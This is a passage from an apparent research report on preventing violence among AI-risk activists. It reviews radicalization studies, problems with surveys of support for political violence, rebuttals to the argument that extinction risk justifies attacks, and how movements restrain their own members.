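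Measuring a proxy for violence makes the trial small enough to run. If the outcome is agreement that violence is sometimes justified, and the programme cuts it from 10% of people to 5%, the same formula gives about 430 people in each arm. This is a good reason to use proxies, but the trial would show only a drop in agreement with that statement, not a drop in violence.

### Factors linked to belief and to action

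Researchers can also look for characteristics that are more common among extremists than among other people. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) is the largest collection of such evidence. It is a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes reviews of social policy research. The review combines 127 studies from democratic countries, containing 206 separate samples, and analyses three outcomes separately: radical attitudes (supporting or justifying violence for a cause), radical intentions (being willing to take part in it) and radical behaviours (having taken part in it).

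Only 22 of the 206 samples included a measure of behaviour, and 10 of those relied on people reporting their own violence in a questionnaire. The other 12 compared known terrorists with the general population or with nonviolent radicals. The review also cites McCauley and Moskalenko's estimate of how few people with radical beliefs ever act, without independently confirming it.

The results are correlations, which run from −1 through 0 (no relationship) to 1. For attitudes, the strongest was −.55 for feeling a duty to obey the law, which went with less support for violence. Dehumanising other people had the highest positive correlation, .43, but that figure came from two samples with only 394 people in total, and its plausible range was .01 to .72. Depression had a correlation of zero. For intentions, the strongest factor was identity fusion (a feeling of being one with a group) at .52, while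 education and income were around −.03. For behaviour, previous imprisonment had the highest correlation, .63, and recent job loss had .37. A religious upbringing and religious conversion were both at .01.

Several factors differ between belief and action.

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical attitudes | | .48 | .30 |
| Being male | .10 | .10 | .39 |
| Unemployment | .05 | .06* | .19 |
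| Friends involved in crime or extremism | .17 | | .30 |
| Criminal history | .29 | | .35 |
| Anger | .14 | .40 | .20* |
| Thrill-seeking | .31 | | .19 |
| Feeling a duty to obey the law | −.55 | | −.22 |
| Education | −.07 | −.03* | −.04* |

*The plausible range includes zero. Blank cells had no pooled estimate.

Sex and unemployment are only weakly related to approving of violence but more strongly related to committing it. The same is true of friends' influence, which fits Owen, the invented recruit who followed a friend. Anger is strongly linked to saying one would use violence, but its link to having used it is uncertain. Overall, Wolfowicz and colleagues concluded that factors familiar from ordinary crime had the largest relationships, while some of the factors most central to official risk assessments had fairly small ones.

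These figures are weak grounds for choosing a programme. In 186 of the 206 samples, researchers measured everything at one time, so they could not tell whether a factor came before the extremism or after it. A man may lose his job, for example, because he has become an extremist. Results for the same factor also varied between studies, and for behaviour the variation was high for 19 of the 33 factors.

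The correlations are also a poor basis for identifying individuals. The imaginary screening tool caught 90% of attackers while flagging 1% of other people. A rough comparison can be made by assuming that a risk factor is a bell-shaped score on which attackers average higher than others, and that the correlation came from a study with equal numbers of both. A correlation of .30 then puts attackers about 0.63 standard deviations above everyone else, and a cut-off that flags 1% of harmless people catches between 4% and 5% of attackers. With a correlation of .63, the figure for imprisonment, it catches about 24%. Matching the imaginary tool would take a correlation of about .87. Other assumptions would change these numbers, and combining factors would improve them, but many existing tools count factors as if each mattered equally. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that this can flag many harmless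 people and stigmatise whole communities.

Some factors linked to violent intentions would be particularly unhelpful as warning signs in an AI risk group, because they also describe its best volunteers. These include commitment to a cause (a correlation of .43), the intention to take part in legal activism (.44) and past activism (.33). It is more useful to distinguish harmonious passion, in which an activity is one part of a person's life, from obsessive passion, in which it consumes their life or identity. Harmonious passion correlated with violent intentions at .16 and obsessive passion at .50. Both correlations come from the same small set of samples, 922 people in all, and they don't show whether obsession leads to violent intentions. Still, encouraging an exhausted volunteer to take a week off is kind, and the evidence mildly supports it.

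Newer reviews have added little on this question. *Is radicalization a family issue?* (Zych and Nasaescu, 2022) covered only family-related factors and programmes, which an AI risk group has little influence over. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme*, a later overview of the same body of work, still relied on the 2021 review for its general account of risk factors.

### Surveys that overstate support for violence

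Much of the evidence on attitudes comes from questionnaires, and small changes in a question can change the result severalfold. A common question in American surveys asks how justified people feel it is for their own party to use violence to advance its political goals. The five answers run from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers often count every answer except "not at all" as support. Someone who clicks at random therefore has an 80% chance of being counted as a supporter. Westwood and colleagues calculate that in the extreme case where nobody supported violence but 31% of respondents clicked at random, the survey would show 24.8% support (0.31 × 0.8).

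"Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence" reports four survey experiments with about 4,900 people, starting two days after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Participants saw a news story about a specific attack and were asked whether it was justified, rather than being asked about "violence" in general. To check whether they had paid attention, they were also asked which state the story took place in. In the first experiment, about a driver who hit political opponents with a car, 38% of the people who failed the check called the attack justified, compared with 12% of those who passed. When the story was about a political murder, the figures were 34% and 4%.

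"Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence" found a median of 2.9% support, compared with 18.5% in earlier estimates. Inattentive respondents might really support violence more than attentive ones do, but even under generous assumptions about them, the true figure would be at most 6.86%.

Careless answers can also create false links between characteristics and violent attitudes, because an inattentive person tends to give odd answers to every question. In one of the experiments, the most aggressive personality was associated with 82 points more support for violence than the least aggressive when the researchers used everyone's answers to the usual question. The difference was 20 points when they used a more precise question and only attentive respondents. Some of the correlations in the Campbell review may be too high for the same reason, since most of its samples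 measured attitudes or intentions by questionnaire.

Kalmoe and Mason, the political scientists who devised the common question, replied that both teams' results showed violent views varying with partisan context, so politics matters as well as personality. That is a fair point about who holds violent views, but it does little to defend the high estimates of how many people hold them. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a later study that also asked about specific acts, found that 3% of Americans supported assault, 2.4% arson and 1.7% murder for political reasons.

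In *Support for Violence in the U.S*, Ryan Kennedy (2025), a political scientist at Ohio State University, asked 520 Americans standard poll questions and then had an AI system interview each of them to find out what they meant by their answers. About 33% of Democrats agreed that "the use of force" was justified to remove President Trump from office. When the AI asked what they had pictured, 57% of those who agreed described legal steps such as impeachment. Only 17 people, or 8% of the Democrats, seemed to mean violence in response to what Trump had already done.

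In a second survey of 502 people, Kennedy asked whether citizens are ever justified in resorting to violence for political goals, and 14.5% said yes, sometimes. Many were thinking of the American Revolution or the French resistance to the Nazis, and under 3% of the sample meant the United States today. An AI model sorted the answers, and Kennedy read every interview as a check but called the results preliminary. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's democracy institute, IDEA, reports that answers became more polarised after people clarified what they meant, which suggests that the conversation itself shaped some opinions. People may also soften a violent view when someone asks them to explain it.

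*Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, by the University of California, Davis, of 8,248 adults in May and June 2025. The researchers defined violence as physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury, which makes the term less vague. Even so, 35.6% said that it was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims, up from 32.3% a year earlier. Only 1.8% were very or completely willing to injure someone themselves, and 1.8% to kill someone. Willingness to injure had not changed, and willingness to kill had fallen slightly. None of the 20 aims involved AI. The nearest was probably protecting the environment or stopping climate change, for which 8.9% thought violence usually or always justified.

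The 35.6% who justified violence for at least one of 20 aims is partly a result of asking so many questions. If everyone rejected violence but had an independent 2% chance of ticking the wrong box on each question, a third of them would still appear to justify it at least once. Mistakes cannot explain the whole figure, because in practice they cluster in the same careless people, and several of the aims had more than 10% support. But the figure should not be reported as the share of Americans who support violence.

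The two teams disagree about how to handle careless respondents. Westwood and colleagues offer a neutral middle answer that inattentive people can choose without inflating the results. Wintemute and colleagues leave it out because they think it encourages people to stop thinking, and instead count only answers stronger than "sometimes". Either approach is better than counting every answer except "never". But even the lower UC Davis figures are proxies for violence. The 1.8% who reported a willingness to kill would represent nearly five million American adults, while 48 incidents were recorded in 2019. The UC Davis researchers warn that people who say they are willing will not necessarily act.

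An AI risk group could survey its own members, but it would need to describe specific acts, check that people are paying attention, and put the same questions to a comparison group. Even then, the result would be rough. Suppose 3% of 500 members, or 15 people, approve of setting fire to an empty office. In one of Westwood and colleagues' experiments, about 2.7% of respondents appeared to be trolling, so the group could not tell whether the 15 were serious. With an anonymous survey, the group also would not know whom to talk to.

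A survey could still help by showing members how many of them reject violence. Veronica Pear, senior author of the UC Davis study, said in UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* that prevention can build on the fact that most people reject violence. If 97% of members said they do, organisers could tell everyone, and the next person who posts something like Ruth's message would have less reason to imagine that many others silently agree.

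### Applying the research to AI risk groups

Little of this research covers movements that resemble AI risk groups. In the Campbell review, 96 of the 206 samples covered mixed or unspecified ideologies. Another 75 concerned Islamist extremism or consisted entirely of Muslims, while 9 concerned the far right and 23 the far left. The left-wing samples are perhaps the closest to AI risk groups, since some left-wing activists also want governments to restrain companies. Only one of those 23 samples, from Germany, measured behaviour, and it relied on self-reported violence. The review's search ended in March 2020, three years before PauseAI was founded.

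Measuring a prevention programme's success by how many people quit a movement could make things worse among AI risk groups, because their aims differ from those of jihadist and far-right movements. A jihadist organisation generally wants its recruits to support violence, so helping someone leave it usually also moves them away from violence. PauseAI wants a treaty, which requires the sympathy of politicians and voters, and an attack by one of its members would set it back. Leaving PauseAI could therefore mean leaving the people most likely to argue against violence, although quitting might still be good for someone worn out by the subject.

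Recruitment also differs. Violent groups often look for people who might fight, and supply them with contacts and encouragement. People usually come to AI risk groups through an article, a podcast or a friend, and the organisers then ask them to write to their representatives. Someone who turns to violence has to find encouragement elsewhere or do without it, so research on isolation, friendship and splinter groups is likely to be more relevant than research on recruiters and propaganda.

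Some risk factors, such as perceived discrimination and hostility to another religion or ethnic group, also have no obvious equivalent among people who fear a technology, many of whom have friends at the companies they criticise. But "realistic threat", which the reviewers define as a powerful outside group endangering the survival of one's own, applies closely. Someone who thinks AI companies are about to kill everyone feels such a threat in an extreme form. Realistic threat correlated at .35 with radical attitudes and .26 with radical intentions.

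There is some reason to think parts of the research transfer. For most factors, Wolfowicz and colleagues found no significant difference between ideologies. Thrill-seeking, for instance, was associated with support for violence in left-wing, right-wing and mixed samples. But most of these comparisons concerned attitudes. For behaviour, the reviewers had enough data to compare ideologies on only four factors, and all four comparisons were between Islamist and mixed samples.

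A factor that holds across movements can still be misleading in a particular group. Previous imprisonment, for any offence, had the strongest link with violent behaviour of any factor in the review. In Stop AI, that factor would single out Wynd Kaufmyn, whose offence was locking OpenAI's doors during a protest.

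## The argument from extinction risk to violence

Ruth, the invented member who wrote that anyone who sabotaged the labs would be doing right, had an argument for that view. Deleting her post would not answer it, so a group that wants to keep her needs to understand her reasoning and where it goes wrong.

Many of the people who make this argument in public don't fear AI at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks AI may well kill everyone, collected examples from X in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), which he wrote after the attack on Sam Altman's home. One person had asked Holly Elmore of PauseAI US why she didn't bomb a data center if stopping AI was so important. Others called people who expect extinction but reject violence cowards, or said they couldn't really believe extinction was coming.

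Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. If AI companies carry on, AI will probably kill everyone, and soon.
2. Lawful campaigning will not stop them in time.
3. Attacking the people or buildings involved would make extinction less likely.
4. When billions of lives are at stake, the usual moral rules against violence lapse.
5. The person considering violence can judge all this well enough to act on it.

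People use this argument in two ways. Someone who fears AI may accept all five premises and conclude that violence is right. A critic may notice that the campaigners are peaceful and conclude that they don't believe the warning. Both inferences fail if any of the later premises is false, because a person can then sincerely expect extinction and still have good reason not to hurt anybody. Members of an AI risk group joined because of the warning, so the group can hardly dispute it and has to answer the other premises.

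### Whether an attack would help

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban on superintelligence, argues that violence by individuals could not prevent extinction even if the danger is as great as he thinks. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he says that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the company down, Google would replace him. If one AI company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought, since Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. If one researcher stopped work, someone else would make the same discovery a few months later. Blocking a coal plant keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, but he argues that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

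Yudkowsky compares attacking AI companies to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. A commenter objected that no attacker would recognise himself in this comparison, because Altman is connected to AI and puppies have nothing to do with cancer. The attacker may think he is buying time or, as another commenter suggested, hope to frighten the rest of the industry. These are better versions of the argument, but intimidation would have to work on every company in every country with enough chips, for as long as the danger lasted. Frightened companies can also hire guards and become more secretive without slowing down. After the attack on his home, Altman asked people to tone down the rhetoric, and wrote in the same post that technological progress could make the future "unbelievably good".

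An attack could also make extinction more likely, by costing the movement the support that a ban needs. Let p be the chance of extinction if nobody attacks, q the chance after an attack, N the number of people alive and H the number of people the attack itself kills. The expected number of lives saved is

(p − q) × N − H

Being very sure of extinction makes p large, but the result depends on the difference between p and q. If both are 99%, the attack achieves nothing and H people are dead. If q is higher than p, a large N makes the attack worse. As Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote, in a line that Mowshowitz quotes, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Suppose an attacker sees a one-in-a-million chance that his act would prevent extinction and overlooks a two-in-a-million chance that it would wreck the treaty that was going to prevent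 it. Counting only the first chance, he expects to save 8,000 people, but counting both, he should expect to kill 8,000, besides anyone he hurts directly. Nobody can estimate chances that small, and a desperate person is likely to think of the ways his act could prevent extinction and forget the ways it could cause it.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about the empirical question of how much support a movement loses by using violence. He cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often. One commenter replied that violent movements that win tend to hide or excuse what they did, which makes the record look more peaceful than it was. Another, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent ones don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. An attack that doesn't work does only harm,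 even if it doesn't backfire.

For now the public seems to oppose violence. Mowshowitz was alarmed by an Instagram comment section that cheered the attack on Altman, and by polls suggesting that large parts of the public no longer oppose political violence. But Westwood and colleagues showed that such polls tend to overstate support. Garen Wintemute, on UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* page, says that people who promote violence "do not have the public's support".

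### Replies that outlast a change in the facts

These replies depend on current facts. They would be weaker if one company had a lead that nobody could close, if a single team knew something that others couldn't rediscover, or if the public came to admire attackers. None of that appears to be true, but AI changes every month and members follow it closely. Someone who has heard only that violence doesn't work may treat that claim as an open question and look for exceptions. A frightened person can also become convinced that the facts have changed when they haven't.

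Mowshowitz says violence would be immoral even if it worked. He also complains that when people mention only that it wouldn't work, critics treat this as an admission that they would otherwise support it. The complaint is fair, since most people stress the practical objection because they take the moral one for granted. But Ruth may no longer take it for granted, so a moderator talking to her should state the moral objection explicitly.

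The rule against violence should hold even when the stakes are high, partly because people with opposing views also think their stakes are high. Mowshowitz reports that some supporters of faster AI development have called for violence against its opponents, reasoning that AI could cure diseases and so anyone who delays it is a murderer. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said an investor had called for violence against him. Clayton Waagner, the anti-abortion extremist, was presumably sincere too. An exception for everyone who sincerely believes they are preventing mass death would cover all of these people, including whoever wanted to attack PauseAI's volunteers.

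Others appeal to self-defence. Criminal law generally lets people use force to protect others, but only against an imminent attack that nothing milder would stop. An executive asleep at home isn't attacking anybody, and a person with time to plan an arson has time to try other means. Someone who expects extinction could answer that this idea of imminence is too narrow, because once a superintelligence attacks it will be too late to respond. That is a serious point and a good argument for acting early through governments, which can weigh a distant threat in public before they act, whereas nobody checks a lone attacker's reasoning.

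His argument also needs all five premises to be true. If he is 80% sure of each, and they are independent, he should be only about 33% sure that all five hold (0.8⁵), and he cannot undo the act if one turns out to be false. If 10,000 people consider the argument and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly deciding that violence would help, on average ten of them will, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 22,000. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can act alone, the person who acts is likely to be the one who has misjudged the most. So if Ruth finds that nobody she respects agrees with her about sabotage, that is good evidence against her judgement, even if all of them are right about AI. This reply may suit people on the Effective Altruism Forum who don't believe in absolute moral rules. It only works if the people Ruth respects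 say clearly what they think.

### Force by states and violence by individuals

In a 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on the most powerful AI and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His critics say this leaves him no standing to reject violence. Opponents have since quoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he says he never used, and even for nuking them, which he rejects outright. When he objects to the first phrase, some reply that it means the same thing. An airstrike is a bombing, so the paraphrase is understandable, but it omits that he meant governments enforcing an existing ban after diplomacy had failed.

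Yudkowsky separates lawful from unlawful force by whether people can foresee and avoid it. Taxpayers know that paying keeps the police away. His organisation's draft treaty would confine the specialised chips for large AI systems to a limited number of data centers under international supervision, and a company could avoid all force by not building an illegal data center. A person whose gate is set on fire at four in the morning could not have prevented it by following a rule. Yudkowsky says he was blunt about airstrikes because vague warnings have helped start wars, citing Hitler's reading of British messages about Poland and Saddam Hussein's miscalculation over Kuwait.

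The policy is still open to objection. A strike on a nuclear-armed state's data center could lead to nuclear war, a risk Yudkowsky considers small and would accept. Lawful punishment can also be excessive. Stop AI once proposed life in prison for exceeding a computing limit that dozens of AI models had already passed. But voters and legislators can reject a bad proposal before anyone gets hurt.

One commenter thought the line between legitimate and illegitimate force didn't fall between states and everyone else. Parliament's cause against Charles I was legitimate, in this view, because it upheld norms that the king was violating, whatever Parliament's official standing. The commenter added that people without recourse will defend themselves, and that nobody should hope that clear-headed people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. The example of Parliament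 is a good objection to the idea that only states can ever use force rightly, but it doesn't justify a lone attacker, who has consulted nobody. Parliament was an assembly that argued in public and appealed to shared rules.

The misquotation may itself encourage violence. An isolated reader who keeps hearing that the best-known figure in the field wants data centers bombed may wrongly conclude that he would approve of an attack, even if the people repeating the claim mean to discredit him.

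### Why the argument persuades people

The premises are easier to accept for someone who thinks there is no time left. In an October 2024 podcast, Sam Kirchner said that Stop AI's members didn't care about their criminal records because "we're going to be dead here pretty soon". Prison, a ruined career and a family's grief are weaker deterrents for people who don't expect to live with them for long. Mauro Lubrano's account of anti-technology extremism for ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre, describes a similar outlook, in which an imminent apocalypse will sweep away the existing order and usher in a new one. People who fear extinction from AI also believe that little time is left, but they have no reason to hasten the collapse because they expect nothing good to follow it.

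The argument also draws on a sense of duty. *Death and Desperation*, an early post on LessWrong, raised a concern about the community's habit of telling people to "do something" about AI. This advice had led many people into safety research, which the author thought was generally good. But when people believe their families are in danger, the same advice "becomes a war cry", and a lonely person with little to lose may dream of becoming humanity's saviour. The post offered no solution and asked readers for one. Its score was −3 after five votes, until a commenter upvoted it for raising an important point. The taunts on X appeal to the same sense of duty by making violence the test of whether a person is serious. Yudkowsky tells young readers that anyone who taunts them into a fight expects to gain from it.

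People are also more open to violence when they believe they cannot bring about change lawfully. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls this belief the most consistent precondition for moving from grievance to action. Laws and regulators take years to adapt, while AI spreads in months. People may therefore conclude that nobody in power will act in time, and they may sometimes be right. The article is theoretical and does not test its claims, and it acknowledges that hardly anyone with such a grievance has acted on it. It also warns that treating scepticism about AI as a sign of extremism would strengthen the belief that nobody will listen.

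Some survey evidence links feeling ignored or excluded to support for undemocratic practices or violence. *Fueling the fire* (2026) surveyed 1,713 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. Dolan (2026) explains in *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* that intense anger tended to go with support for undemocratic practices only among people who felt that politicians ignored them. The researchers interviewed different people as the campaign went on, so they could not track changes in any one person's views. Hedrih (2026), in *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions*, describes a survey in four European countries that linked support for violence to feeling that one's group is shut out of society. The strength of that link depended on how people felt about politics.

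Like campaigners, AI companies and their investors tell the public that nothing can be done when they describe AI adoption as inevitable and disruptive, as they often do. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that this language can create desperation.

### The dispute over rhetoric

After Kirchner's disappearance, Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalize anxious followers. She sees the same dynamics as in past apocalyptic movements, and her best evidence is Stop AI's language. Kirchner wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. His co-founder Guido Reichstadter wrote in 2024 that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the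 danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head".

City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, sees four warning signs in Kirchner's case: a disaffected young person, an obsession with abstract risks, certainty of being in the right, and a community that keeps raising the moral stakes. The magazine adds that none is unique to AI activism. The list describes Kirchner fairly well, but it would also describe much of any student protest movement. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blames the extinction-risk movement for two attacks on Altman's home in one weekend. It is doubtful that the second was aimed at Altman, because an OpenAI spokesperson said the gunshot that Sunday had no connection to him.

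Advocates reply that a warning they believe to be true is not incitement, and American law supports them. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Yudkowsky argues that whether AI is dangerous cannot depend on how an unstable listener might react to hearing it. He says leaders must ask their followers to be peaceful, but nobody can expect them to succeed every time. Mowshowitz objects to the term "stochastic terrorism", which refers to the idea that hostile talk makes a speaker responsible when some unpredictable person attacks. He quotes a commentator who notes that the American left and right have each used the term against the other.

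The critics also have to account for AI executives' own frequent warnings of disaster, which X users pointed out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. After the attack, Altman asked the public to calm down, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* raised the question of who had inflamed the debate in the first place.

Even if a statement is legal, a campaigner may have good reason not to make it. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post compared careless speakers to drunk drivers, who go to jail for deaths they didn't intend because those deaths were foreseeable. The comparison is weak because drunk driving protects nobody, while a correct warning about AI could save everyone. But foreseeable harm is a good reason to leave out words that add nothing to the warning. Reichstadter's sentence about bullets, for example, told his readers nothing new about AI.

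Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and one person who feared this has allegedly carried out an attack. Hearing the warning therefore can't make the average listener much more likely to turn violent. Hearing accusations of murder every day in a small group, while already desperate, might have a much larger effect, but the few known cases provide too little evidence to show how large.

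### Fear of technology and support for violence

A 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* bears on the critics' claim. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (Jordyn Abrams, GNET, 2026) quotes the study as finding a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. "Robust" usually means that a link survives when researchers change the statistical model, but such a link can still be small.

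An association also can't show that fear leads people to support violence. People who already approve of violence may be drawn to frightening accounts of technology, or feeling ignored by politicians could produce both the fear and the support. Careless answers could also create a false association. Suppose 900 of 1,000 respondents answer carefully, 30% of them fear technology, and 3% support violence whether they fear it or not. The other 100 click at random, so half of them appear fearful and, on the common five-point question, 80% appear to support violence. The survey would then show 15% support among fearful people and about 9% among the rest, despite no real connection. If more than half of the careful respondents feared technology, the random answers would instead make fearful people appear less supportive of violence than the rest.

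Even a real effect on attitudes might not carry over to acts. In Pear, *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* (2026), a survey of 8,620 American adults, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call violence justified for at least one of 17 aims but no more willing to commit it. Fear of technology also includes worries about jobs and surveillance, so people who expect extinction may be a small part of those who fear technology. The finding is a reason to take the critics seriously and run better studies, but it would not justify treating a frightened person as a threat.

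### What to say and what to drop

Mowshowitz gives the most specific advice. He wants people who fear AI to stop calling developers murderers or evil, even if they think the words are accurate, and to stop saying after an attack that the labs brought it on themselves or that violence was inevitable. He accepts plain statements of cause and effect, such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", and any honest estimate of how likely that is. He also criticised PauseAI for using its statement on the attack to argue that the world needed a thriving pause movement. An unfriendly reader could take that to mean more attacks would follow if the movement didn't grow.

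The distinction he draws is between a claim about AI and an accusation against a person. Other wording can be changed on similar grounds:

| Risky wording | Wording that keeps the warning | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI wants you dead." | "I think what OpenAI is building could kill us all, and its staff are wrong about the danger." | Drops a false claim about motive |
| "We have two years left." | "It could happen within two years. I may be wrong, and a later ban would still be worth having." | Admits doubt about the deadline |
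| "Nobody is going to stop them." | "No law stops them yet, and we are asking for one." | Leaves a lawful route open |
| "It's up to you." | "Thousands of people are working on this. You can take a week off." | Shares out the duty |
| "Violence would hurt our cause." | "Don't hurt anyone. It's wrong, and it would also hurt our cause." | Adds a reason that doesn't depend on tactics |

Nobody appears to have tested these sentences, so the case for them rests on indirect evidence about anger, despair and closed routes. The sentences also have to be true. Someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely shouldn't say 20% in public to keep people calm, because members would find out and stop believing the reassurances too. They can still be honest about how uncertain the date is and what remains to be done.

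Hope is useful, but it shouldn't be the only thing keeping a member from violence. If organisers tell members to stay peaceful because the campaign is winning, members lose that reason when the campaign loses a vote. Something that matters to them now would be a more lasting reason. *People who think the world lacks meaning* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that links seeing the world as meaningless to support for political violence, and suggests that simple exercises in finding everyday meaning could reduce violent intentions. Instead of exercises, an AI risk group could hold dinners where members talk about something other than AI.

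Yudkowsky ends his essay by hoping that everyone survives, and adds, "Sam Altman too." A community member who shares that hope has a reason not to attack Altman even if the campaign is losing.

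## How movements restrain their own members

The other members of Ruth's forum are the people best placed to talk her out of admiring sabotage. An internal brake is anything that members of a movement do to hold each other back from more violence. Examples include a quiet word after a meeting, a rule about protest signs, or a defence fund's refusal to pay an arsonist's lawyer.

*The internal brakes on violent escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2019) presents a typology of the ways groups limit their own violence. It starts from the observation that hardly any group, even a terrorist group, is as violent as it could be. Policing and public hostility are part of the reason, but members also restrain each other, and researchers had mostly studied how groups become more violent.

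### Three movements

Busher and colleagues compared jihadi networks in Britain and abroad up to 2016, the British far right of the 1990s, and the British animal liberation movement from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. They chose movements that differed as much as possible in ideology and in how much violence they used. A kind of restraint found among both people planning bombings and people rescuing laboratory animals probably isn't specific to one cause.

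The researchers went through court transcripts, memoirs, movement magazines and earlier research, along with a handful of interviews. They noted each occasion when a member warned against escalation, tried to stop it as it happened, or criticised or punished someone for it afterwards. After fifteen revisions, they had sorted these occasions into twenty kinds of brake, grouped under five "logics", or types of reason for holding back.

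| Logic | What one member might say to another |
|---|---|
| Strategic | "We'd lose the public, and the petition is working." |
| Moral | "You can't do that to people." |
| Self-image | "That isn't who we are." |
| View of opponents | "Half of them agree with us." |
| Organisation | Nothing, because the group has taught everyone to lobby and nobody to do anything worse. |

Escalation here means a group going beyond what it already does, so persuading street fighters to leave their knives at home counts as a brake, just as persuading pacifists not to throw a brick does. The researchers study tactics rather than beliefs, as McCauley and Moskalenko do in their action pyramid.

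Busher and colleagues say that their typology describes brakes on violence but does not measure whether they work, and they warn against using it as a checklist. CREST, the British research centre behind the project, points out in a summary that constant talk of nonviolence within a group may mean that nearly all its members oppose violence, or that somebody keeps proposing it. The number of statements PauseAI has made about nonviolence since April 2026 is therefore poor evidence of how safe it is.

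All three movements were also far more violent than any AI risk group. The animal liberation movement is the nearest comparison. Its members believed that a legal industry was killing on an enormous scale and that politicians would not stop it, and very few of them attacked a person.

### Tactics and morals

Strategic brakes were common in all three movements. Veterans of Algeria's civil war warned other jihadis that excessive violence would lose them public support. The British National Party (BNP), a far-right party, turned from street fighting toward elections partly because members had come to doubt they could beat anti-fascists in the street, and partly because it won a London council seat in 1993.

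Alliances can also restrain a movement's members. In early 2026 PauseAI marched past AI companies' London offices alongside people worried about jobs, art and democracy. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that PauseAI's chief executive told them, "We do not agree on everything." Partners like these would probably leave after an attack, which gives members a concrete reason to discourage one. Funders can have a similar effect. According to one commenter on LessWrong, the Survival and Flourishing Fund won't finance anything resembling a call for violence, not even a joke in which a fictional character advocates it.

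Tactical brakes, like any practical argument against violence, may stop working if the facts change. *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (2019), the longer version of the study, quotes Ronnie Lee, founder of the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), a loose network that broke into laboratories and damaged property. Lee said that the ALF's failure so far to kill any of its enemies was a matter of tactics, not principle.

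Moral brakes don't have that weakness, though they often limit who may be hurt without ruling out violence altogether. Al-Qaeda's leaders, for example, published guidelines on whom fighters must not target. Robin Webb, an ALF press officer, made a stricter argument in 1990. He said that arson could not count as mere damage to property, because nobody can search every corner of a department store for mice, rats and spiders, and these animals don't understand fire alarms. Webb showed readers who cared about such animals that arson broke a rule they already accepted, though his argument would move few outsiders.

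The moral argument against violence is easy to make in an AI risk group. Members joined because they don't want people to die, and someone who sets fire to an office at night can't know whether a cleaner is inside. PauseAI's texts vary in how clearly they condemn violence. The *Protesters Code of Conduct* gives only a strategic reason beside its pledge of nonviolence, that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". After the attacks on Sam Altman's home, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called such acts "morally wrong", regardless of their effect on the campaign. PauseAI could fix the omission by adding the words "morally wrong" to the pledge.

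### Self-image and status

Brakes based on self-image were more common in the animal liberation movement than in the other two. Activists compared themselves to Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and their accounts of raids often emphasized the care they took not to harm anyone. When someone violates such a self-image, fellow members may feel disgust before they have worked out whether the act was wrong or unwise.

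The clearest case of members punishing one of their own came in 1995, after activists firebombed an English pub at night while the landlord's family was in the flat upstairs. They attacked the pub because two of its customers were prominent in the trade in live animals. The Animal Liberation Front had a supporters' group that normally gave money to activists facing trial. After a long argument, its members voted narrowly to withhold money from the people charged but to keep offering moral support. Busher and colleagues note that nobody in Britain carried out a similar attack for animal rights afterwards.

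Withholding the money probably mattered, because it removed one of the things that made serious lawbreaking easier. An earlier account of the movement said that young recruits, most of them otherwise law-abiding and short of cash, were encouraged by knowing the ALF would support them financially if the police caught them. But the story of the vote comes from a memoir by an activist, Keith Mann, and the absence of a rare kind of attack after a single vote is weak evidence that the vote prevented it. Other attacks continued, including assaults on two executives in 2001. The vote was also close, even though a family had been at home above the fire.

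An AI risk group that raises money for people arrested at its protests could announce beforehand which acts the fund won't cover. The group will find this far easier to decide before anyone has been arrested than when a friend is in custody.

People also need a way to earn respect without violence. Stop AI found one in November 2025. According to Goldman, a member of its legal team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre, and it made national news. This took nerve and hurt nobody. Quieter work such as translating leaflets deserves public thanks too, or members may conclude that only daring counts. PauseAI says it doesn't want "purity spirals" about being against AI. This is sensible, because when members compete to seem the most committed, the winner may be whoever is willing to do the most extreme thing.

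### How members see their opponents

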